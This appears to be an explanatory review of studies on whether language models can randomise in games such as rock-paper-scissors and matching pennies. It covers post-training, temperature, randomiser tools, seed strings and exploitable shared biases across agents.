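All 20 models correctly gave the equilibrium as one third each. The total variation distance between their moves and equal thirds ranged from 0.107 to 0.667, the highest value possible. The table shows nine of the models.

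| Model | Distance from equal thirds |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.107 |
| GPT-4o | 0.163 |
| o1 | 0.203 |
| Grok-3 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.507 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.637 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 0.667 |

With three moves, this distance equals the largest gap between any move's share and one third. GPT-4 Turbo played one move about 44% of the time. Rolls of a fair die would be at least that uneven in about 7% of sets of 100 games, so this is weak evidence of bias. Qwen 2.5 Max played the same move every time. Seven of the 20 models had distances above 0.5, meaning that each played one move in more than five-sixths of its games.

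Each session started afresh, so these models' moves were independent of each other, but they played some moves far more often than others. Most people have the opposite problem, in that they play the three moves about equally often but their choices depend on earlier moves.

A model that threw rock did not necessarily make a mistake, because the prompt described one game and asked for one move, and every move is a best response to an opponent who plays the uniform mix. But anyone with access to the same model can run it a hundred times, learn what it tends to throw, and exploit the pattern.

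Telling a model to randomise doesn't necessarily help. In *Playing games with Large language models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) had copies of GPT-4o mini play each other with seven different prompts, and rock made up 61% to 90% of the moves. When they added the word "randomly" to one prompt, the share of rock rose from 75% to 90%. When they also stated that randomising was the optimal strategy, the share was 87%.

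### Describing probabilities and following them

Other researchers removed the game and told models which probabilities to use. The models no longer had to choose a mix, so the test measured only whether they could carry one out.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to give a single answer, choosing A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time, so the instruction did affect the answer. When they asked for the whole distribution in a single call, the model described it correctly. Over five such tasks, its single answers averaged a distance of 0.52 from the requested probabilities, compared with 0.03 for its descriptions.

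The equilibrium has one correct description, so a model that always gives its most likely answer can get it right. Such a model can't play the equilibrium, because a mixed strategy requires different answers to the same question.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. The models almost always answered "0" when asked for "1" 49% of the time, and switched to "1" when the requested probability rose just above 50%. In a more realistic problem, five models had to assign a fragment of genetic material to one of two genes. All five correctly reasoned that they should choose gene A 40% of the time, but they hardly ever chose it.

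The results were less clear in a version of matching pennies that paid $1.50 for matching on heads and $1 for matching on tails. The player trying to match should show heads 40% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again jumped from one answer to the other as the researchers varied the payoffs. Three other models followed neither that pattern nor the correct probabilities, although Yang and Zhang report that the models could work out the right strategy.

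### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Jang and colleagues also examined GPT-4o's token scores. Without instructions about probabilities, A scored 6.5 higher than B. When they told the model to choose A 70% of the time, the gap grew to 14.75.

A gap of *g* makes the leading token exp(*g* ÷ *T*) times as likely as the other. With a gap of 14, A is about 1.2 million times as likely as B at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the maximum that OpenAI's interface allows, it is still about 1,100 times as likely. A 70/30 mix needs a ratio of 7 to 3, so the temperature would have to be

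14 ÷ ln(7/3) ≈ 17.

At a temperature of 17, the model would produce mostly nonsense. A token that scores 20 below the top-scoring token is about two billionths as likely to be chosen at temperature 1, but almost a third as likely at temperature 17. A vocabulary contains many thousands of such tokens.

The gap was smaller for a 50/30/20 mix, with the top two answers 3.75 apart, but correcting even that would take a temperature above 7. Experiments support this calculation. Yang and Zhang raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum of 2, with essentially no effect. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures up to 10 on sampling tasks. High temperatures moved the answers closer to the requested distribution, but the answers still failed statistical tests, and many no longer followed the required format.

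### Do newer models do better?

Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the number each model chose most often when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, and how far its answers were from the requested probabilities on two other tasks.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of answers | Distance, fair coin | Distance, equal chances of 1 to 5 |
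|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.475 | 0.743 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.195 | 0.295 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.055 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.455 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.269 | 0.735 |

GPT-5.4 gave far more varied answers than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like a fair coin, but no model did well on everything. All five newer models could, however, write a list of 20 answers in almost exactly the right proportions.

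Gu and colleagues asked three Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect. The prompt told the model to give each server an equal chance so that an attacker could not exploit it. An attacker who knows the frequencies attacks the server inspected least often. If all four are inspected equally often, this attack succeeds 75% of the time, the lowest rate any defender can guarantee. It would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

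### When the model can see its earlier moves

A model in a fresh session has no record of its previous games, even if it threw rock in the last 20. When its context includes its earlier choices, it tends to balance them and so departs from randomness much as people do.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The numbers came up more evenly than when the models gave one at a time, but models trained to follow instructions repeated themselves too rarely. They most often gave no repeats, whereas truly random numbers most often have three. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier choices, its frequencies became roughly equal, but it avoided its recent choices. Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers at once, each with a 15% chance of being "1". Most models gave exactly one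 "1" far too often, so their counts varied too little, as Alice's do when she deals her moves from shuffled cards.

Even balanced frequencies may not mean that a model is playing the equilibrium, because equal thirds are also the obvious guess in the standard game. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, avoided this problem by using a version in which a win with rock pays double and every score has 2 points added. The equilibrium of that version is 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors.

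Six models, among them GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, played 50-round matches against each other and against themselves. On the whole they stayed near equal thirds, as people had done in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, and did not reach the equilibrium through experience. The prompt said only that a win was worth more than a tie and a tie more than a loss, so the models had to learn the exact scores from the results and may never have worked out the equilibrium. The experiment therefore does not show that they knew the equilibrium and failed to play it.

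The models also reacted to results. In half of the 126 records of play that Zheng and colleagues analysed, the model's next move depended significantly on whether it had just won, tied or lost. The same was true of 36 of 90 people. After a loss, GPT-4o and o1 switched more than 70% of the time to the move their last one would have beaten. If a model does this after losing with rock, it plays scissors, so in the standard game its opponent can gain at least 0.4 points on average by throwing rock.

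### Word associations and position

The preference for rock suggests that the words themselves matter. Guo and colleagues checked whether models choose the word they have seen most. In C4, a large collection of web text, "paper" appears 23.7 million times, "rock" 10.7 million and "scissors" only about 490,000. Most models preferred rock, so word frequency cannot be the main reason. They may instead prefer it because it is associated with strength, or because people mildly prefer it themselves. Models also threw rock more often when the researchers added an irrelevant anecdote about a man skipping rocks across a lake.

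They then listed the three moves in all six possible orders. Eleven of the 20 models favoured rock in every order, which supports the idea that the word itself matters. But position also mattered. In 1,000 games per order, GPT-4o threw rock 43–48% of the time when the prompt listed it first, 66–72% when last and 75–92% when in the middle. GPT-4.5 tended to throw whatever beat the first move on the list, apparently treating that move as the opponent's likely throw.

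To remove the influence of familiar words, Guo and colleagues replaced the moves with random ten-letter strings such as "orxtlwsjuf" without changing the rules. The models' choices were still far from evenly distributed. When the researchers reordered the strings for four of the models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to choose the first option, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the middle one. The bias therefore doesn't require word associations, though they can add to it when the options are real words. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that position still affects newer models' choices. Six models from 2026 nearly always chose the first-listed action when the payoffs left them indifferent.

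Yang and Zhang's results suggest that the choice of words and their positions mostly matter when the requested probabilities are tied. When asked to choose "sun" or "moon" with a 50% chance each, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" 98% of the time, averaged over both orders. When the researchers lowered the first word's probability to 49%, the model never chose that word, whether it was "sun" or the first word of any of the ten other pairs they tested. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, all three moves should be equally likely, so these small preferences can decide the move. They help explain why a model prefers rock, but not why it gives the same answer so consistently.

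### The effect of post-training

The better explanation for that consistency is post-training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give good answers. This usually involves several stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers.
- Preference optimisation makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

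Jang and colleagues measured the effect of each training stage in OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every intermediate version. West and Potts compared versions of Llama 3.1 at Rock-Paper-Scissors. The opponent read the model's probabilities before each round and threw whatever beat the model's most likely move. Each version played 500 games of ten rounds.

| Stage completed | OLMo-2 7B: distance from requested probabilities | Llama 3.1 8B: points lost per round | Llama 3.1 70B: points lost per round |
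|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | 0.216 | 0.150 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 0.254 | 0.213 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.411 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 0.401 | 0.336 |

The results get worse at every stage, except at the last stage for the larger Llama model. Meta's own post-trained version of that model lost 0.501 points a round, more than three times as much as the base model. The base models did not randomise well either, so post-training seems to amplify an existing weakness.

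Jang and colleagues ran two further tests to see whether extra training of any kind would do the same damage. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained on large amounts of additional code followed the requested probabilities slightly better than the base model, with a distance of 0.168 compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-trained version. In the second test, they kept the prompt the same and added different fractions of the instruction-training changes to a base model's parameters. The answers were generally further from the requested probabilities when the fraction was larger.

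The token scores show the same change. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit without any reasoning, the post-trained versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B gave a single digit 66% and 69% of the probability, respectively, while their base versions gave no digit more than 14%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that instruction training made number choices less varied in every pair of models it measured. The favourite number differed between models and could not be predicted from the base version.

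One likely reason is that training usually scores answers one at a time. "Rock" is a good reply to a request for a random move, and a grader who sees only that reply cannot tell whether the model would give it every time. If one answer scores slightly higher than the others, training can also push the model to give it more and more often. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers together so that training can reward variety, but they have not tested this.

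It is unclear which training stage contributes most to the problem. Each version of OLMo-2 builds on the one before, so the stages' separate effects are unknown. Jang and colleagues found the problem in a Mistral model that, according to its public description, had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studied a related skill, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), in an earlier Mistral model. Preference optimisation clearly worsened calibration, while the version with only supervised fine-tuning remained better calibrated.

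### Does reasoning cause the problem?

Reasoning can determine a model's answer before the final draw, but models also fail to randomise without reasoning. When Gu and colleagues turned off Qwen3's reasoning and asked for a random number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 every time.

Reasoning could in principle solve the problem by giving the model a procedure to follow. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o name a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. The model applied the rule correctly, but its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. On a task with five equally likely answers, it gave the answer the rule assigned to its number only 37.5% of the time. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports that a longer self-generated seed can work better.

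These failures don't show that language models are inherently unable to mix. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained models to sample from stated distributions and then tested them on different tasks. Qwen3 14B's score on a measure of answer variety rose from 0.30 to 0.83, but a smaller share of its answers were valid.

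## What a source of random numbers repairs in AI agents

To play a mixed equilibrium, an agent has to choose the right probabilities and then produce moves that follow them. Random numbers can help with the second step but not the first. In November 2026, Foster tested the two steps separately in three open language models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

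### A game that tests selection

Standard Rock-Paper-Scissors is a poor test of selection because equal thirds are the obvious guess. Foster used a version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt studied in 2001. The matcher wants both players to make the same choice, and the mismatcher wants the choices to differ. The table shows the payoffs in dollars, matcher's first, when the matcher's prize for matching on heads is largest. The models saw neutral letters, such as J and F, instead of heads and tails.

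| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | 800, 100 | 100, 200 |
| **Matcher: tails** | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

The 800 becomes 400 in a second version and 200 in a third. This changes only the matcher's payoffs, so it changes only the mismatcher's equilibrium mix, just as the sponsor's extra point for Alice changed only Bob's. The matcher should show heads half the time in every version. The mismatcher should show heads with probability 1/2 when the prize is 200, 1/4 when it is 400 and 1/8 when it is 800. At 1/8, heads earns the matcher 1/8 × 800 + 7/8 × 100 = $187.50 on average, and tails earns 1/8 × 100 + 7/8 × 200 = $187.50 too.

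Foster removed the opponent and the prizes to test implementation alone. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. Foster used nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%, and started a new conversation for each decision.

### Without a randomiser

When the models reasoned before answering, all six favoured the side that offered them the larger prize. When that prize was at its largest, they showed heads as the matcher in 95% to 99.7% of games, close to the 96% of people who did so in Goeree and Holt's experiment.

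Many of the models had worked out the equilibrium before choosing. Foster read a sample of replies, including 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, all of which calculated an equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose heads. As the mismatcher, models often chose tails because the equilibrium gives tails more weight, but a model that always reasons this way plays tails every time instead of 7/8 of the time. Other replies chose heads because it raised the two players' combined earnings. Haiku showed heads in about 17% of these games and Gemma in about 15%, fairly close to the correct 12.5%, but apparently only because their replies broke the tie between the two actions in different ways.

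With the largest prize, the matcher does better on average by showing heads whenever the mismatcher shows heads more than one time in eight, as four of the six models did in that role. But a mismatcher who knows heads is coming can show tails every time.

The models also failed to follow the stated probabilities. When these were unequal, the models chose the likelier letter almost every time. The gap between a letter's stated probability and how often the models chose it averaged between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points. A player who always picks the likelier letter would have an average gap of at least 15.4 points on these nine targets.

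When each model made ten decisions in a row and could see its earlier choices, the pattern of its choices changed but still wasn't random. With a target of 50%, five of the six models chose the two letters almost equally often, but they switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. If they played ordinary matching pennies this way for 1 point a round, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win an average of 0.6 to 0.98 points a round.

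Gemma and Qwen also matched the requested proportions too closely. When asked to choose one letter a third of the time, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. Independent draws would give exactly three in only about 12 of the 48. An opponent who kept count could often predict the last few choices, as with Alice's shuffled cards. When the probabilities were unequal, the other four models still chose the more likely letter nearly every time.

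### With a randomiser

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. Each model decided whether to call it, how to use the number and which letter to give as its answer.

On the task with stated probabilities, every model called the tool in more than 99% of decisions. The models nearly always used a correct rule, such as choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Their average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Chance alone would produce errors of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the open models, which had larger samples. The tool therefore almost completely fixed the models' failure to follow the stated probabilities.

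In the game, where the models had to find the right mix themselves, the results varied much more. The table shows how often the models called the tool when the prize for matching on heads was at its smallest and at its largest. It also shows how much an opponent could gain, averaged over all versions of the game, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

| Model | Called the tool, smallest prize | Called the tool, largest prize | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
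|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 96% | 56% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 38% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 2% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 93% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

Gemma almost stopped calling the tool when the prize was large, and it still showed heads as the matcher in 99% of those games. Qwen and Gemini also called it less often as the prize rose. In the replies that Foster read from the games without a tool, Gemma and Gemini calculated how often the mismatcher had to show heads for heads to be the matcher's better choice, and usually concluded that it would show heads that often. This suggests that they called the tool less because their calculations had already picked out one action as best, which left no need for a random number.

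Nemotron, by contrast, randomised with the wrong probabilities. It called the tool in 93% of games with the largest prize, but as the mismatcher it showed heads 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. With the payoffs in the first table, a matcher who always showed heads against this mix would average about $314 instead of $187.50. This case accounts for most of the gain in Nemotron's row.

### How Foster measured the opponent's gain

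Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt in half, using one half to find the opponent's best single action and the other to calculate what that action would earn. Foster then averaged the gain over both roles, all the prizes and all the ways of labelling and ordering the choices.

The split is necessary because chance alone can make small samples look biased. In five tosses of a fair coin, the more frequent side accounts for 69% of the tosses on average. If the same five replies determined both the opponent's action and its earnings, the opponent would seem to profit even from a perfect randomiser.

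With the tool available, an opponent could still gain about 4% to 14% against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron. Foster could not distinguish the gains against Haiku and Luna from zero, but this doesn't show that these two models are safe from exploitation. Foster collected only ten replies per prompt from each commercial model, and the 95% interval for Luna runs from −1.9% to 9.3%.

This game is not zero-sum, so an opponent can also gain without the model losing, whereas in Rock-Paper-Scissors every point an opponent gained would come from the model. A matcher who always shows heads gains a great deal against Nemotron's faulty mix, yet Nemotron then averages about $169, more than its equilibrium payoff of $150. Gemma's habit is more harmful to Gemma. If the opponent always answers its heads with tails, Gemma averages about $101 as the matcher instead of $187.50.

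### When someone else supplies the random move

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, gave models playing a horse-racing game a random move, so they only had to decide whether to use it. In the game, which is based on an old Chinese story, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. Each round, both players simultaneously pick an unused horse, and the faster horse earns a point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium, but this is less obvious than playing each move a third of the time in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Before each choice, the system privately suggested one of the player's remaining horses, drawn at random.

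Yang measured randomisation by how closely a model followed these suggestions. In the first round, choosing the suggested horse multiplies the odds that the model is randomising by about 4.6, while choosing another horse divides them by 2.5.

The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the suggestions, even when told that random choice was the equilibrium. Doubao kept using its fastest horse early, whatever happened in earlier races. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the suggestions more often when told the equilibrium, especially against each other. Against the weaker models, they stopped randomising and exploited their opponents' fixed habits. A prompt that included the old story and encouraged clever play sometimes led even these stronger models to follow fixed plans. With that prompt, o4-mini first guessed that random choice was the equilibrium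 but later doubted it.

These results come from only ten tournaments per pair of models, and all five models date from 2025. The prompt with the hint supplied the right mix and the random draw. A model that took the suggestions may simply have been following advice, so its play is weak evidence that it would have recognised the need to randomise by itself.

### A random string that the model writes itself

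An agent without a randomiser can try to make its own random numbers. *String Seed of Thought*, by Kou Misaki and Takuya Akiba, describes prompting a model to write a complex random string, use the whole string to make its choice, and then answer. The model decides how to turn the string into a choice. One common method is to add up the numerical codes that computers use for the characters, divide the sum by the number of options and use the remainder to pick one.

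Suppose the model writes "k7Qz". The character codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which sum to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2. If 0 stands for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, the model plays scissors. If the last character were y instead of z, the sum would be 364, the remainder would be 1 and the model would play paper.

The randomness still comes from the sampler. In a one-word answer, the sampler has only one opportunity to vary the move, and one word is usually overwhelmingly likely. Generating a long string allows variation at many points, which the sum combines.

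Misaki and Akiba prove a limit on how far the final move's probabilities can be from equal thirds, assuming that the characters are independent and the number of options is prime, as three is. The limit depends on each character's distance, which is the total variation distance between the distribution of its remainder and a uniform one. The final move's distance from equal thirds is at most about 0.7 times the product of the characters' doubled distances, so every character with a distance below one half lowers the limit. If each character has a distance of 0.2, the limit is 0.018 after four characters and less than 0.0001 after ten. The observed frequencies in a finite set of games will also vary by chance.

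Adding up several independent characters can produce a nearly even move, even if each character is heavily biased. Suppose one remainder came up 78% of the time, as often as GPT-4o gave 42 as its random number, and the other two came up 11% each. A move based on one character would be 0.45 away from equal thirds, while one based on the sum of ten independent characters would be only 0.012 away.

Real strings roughly satisfy the independence assumption. Misaki and Akiba examined 5,000 strings generated by DeepSeek-R1, averaging 45 characters, and found that neighbouring characters had nearly independent remainders. Longer strings are not always better. On a task with nine options, the distance from the target fell from 0.45 with eight characters to 0.14 with about 26, then rose to 0.26 with about 142. They attribute the rise to arithmetic errors.

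The method worked well on Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the target was one third for each move. In sets of 100 answers, QwQ-32B's distance from that target fell from 0.44 to 0.05, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.34 to 0.14. An ordinary pseudorandom generator averaged 0.07 in the same test, because random choices rarely split evenly.

Misaki and Akiba also had a model play matches of 100 rounds against ten strong Rock-Paper-Scissors bots, including Iocaine Powder and Greenberg. With the string prompt, the model's average score stayed near zero. It scored worse with a prompt that told it to play the equilibrium without writing a string, and it lost consistently when it could choose freely. The bots saw the full history of moves, but the model did not. Its moves therefore could not depend on earlier rounds, and the bots could exploit only uneven frequencies, so the result doesn't show that the model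 would stay unpredictable if it saw the history. Luck alone could also move a perfect player's average over ten such matches by about 5 points in either direction.

### Why one random number fails where a string can work

Jang and colleagues concluded that giving a model a sampling algorithm does not solve the problem. Part of their evidence was that when GPT-4o wrote its own number to choose between two answers, the number always fell below the cut-off of 0.7. But with Misaki and Akiba's prompt, the same model's distance from a 30/70 target fell from 0.30 to 0.11, compared with an average of 0.04 for a pseudorandom generator. Jang and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems too broad, although their evidence against using a single number is strong.

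Checking whether a number is below 0.7 uses little more than its first digit, so a bias in choosing that digit biases the answer, whereas the remainder of a sum depends on every character. GPT-4o also sometimes ignored its own number, most often on a task with five unequal options, where its answer matched the number only 20% of the time. Misaki and Akiba stress that the model has to write out the calculation, because reasoning models may otherwise invent a derivation without using the string. Neither study compared the two procedures on the same task, so differences in the prompts may also have contributed.

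A string does not help if the model uses only a predictable part of it. QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7. In 50 of its 1,000 answers, it chose heads or tails from the first character alone. Of these 50 strings, 45 began with 7, and those 45 produced 43 tails and 2 heads. Small models can also struggle with the calculation. The method made Qwen3 1.7B considerably worse at imitating a fair coin.

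### Delegating a decision to an agent

When a person asks an agent to play a mixed strategy and knows the right probabilities, Foster recommends stating them and supplying a randomiser. If the model has to choose the probabilities, Foster suggests checking its choices before deployment, though this can only detect a bias, not correct it. Each version of the prompt should be checked separately, because combining the results can hide a bias. When indifferent, the models tended to choose the first-listed action, but as the matcher they still chose each action about half the time overall because Foster had listed each one first equally often.

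The person also has to decide whether the model or a separate program handles the draw. A model that calls a randomiser can still output a different move from the one the number selects, because its final answer determines the move. In a stricter arrangement, the model states the probabilities, and an ordinary program draws the move and plays it. Jang and colleagues tested only the drawing step, using GPT-4o on five tasks, and the results were never more than 0.045 from the requested probabilities. This arrangement repairs only how the move is drawn and played. If the model supplies a wrong probability, such as Nemotron's 31% where 12.5% was correct, the program will still use it.

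The random number must stay hidden until the opponent has committed to a choice, because anyone who sees it and knows the rule for using it also knows the move. Foster's tool generated its numbers from a recorded seed so that other researchers could replay the experiment, but in a real contest that seed would have to stay secret. A string that the model writes itself must also stay hidden, because an opponent who can read it can add up the characters too. The sampler's temperature must also be above zero. At zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token, so a copy of the model with the same prompt should produce the same string and the same move.

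### Many agents built on one model

Agents built on the same model can share a weakness even if they belong to different people and never communicate. Foster estimated how often two copies of a model would choose the same action given the same prompt. Equilibrium players would agree half the time. As matchers in the game with the largest prize, two copies of Gemma agreed 99% of the time without the tool and 98% with it. Two copies of Haiku agreed 90% of the time without the tool and 52% with it.

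When agents share a bias, an opponent can learn from one how to beat another. Bob needs roughly 400 rounds to detect that a player throws rock 40% of the time. If 100 agents share that bias, he gets as much evidence from playing four rounds against each, and no owner sees enough games to notice the problem. Foster compares this with algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm.

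How far a weakness carries over to other agents depends on its cause. The large prize led most of the models to choose heads regardless of the letters and their order, so other agents would probably behave similarly in a similar game. A preference for the first option is harder to exploit, because the opponent has to know how each agent's prompt lists the options. Foster leaves open whether these biases persist in other settings and whether adaptive opponents would learn to exploit them.

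Even agents that play the right mix of moves need separate random draws. If 100 agents used the same random number in the same round, each would look unpredictable on its own, but an opponent who saw one agent's move could predict the other 99.
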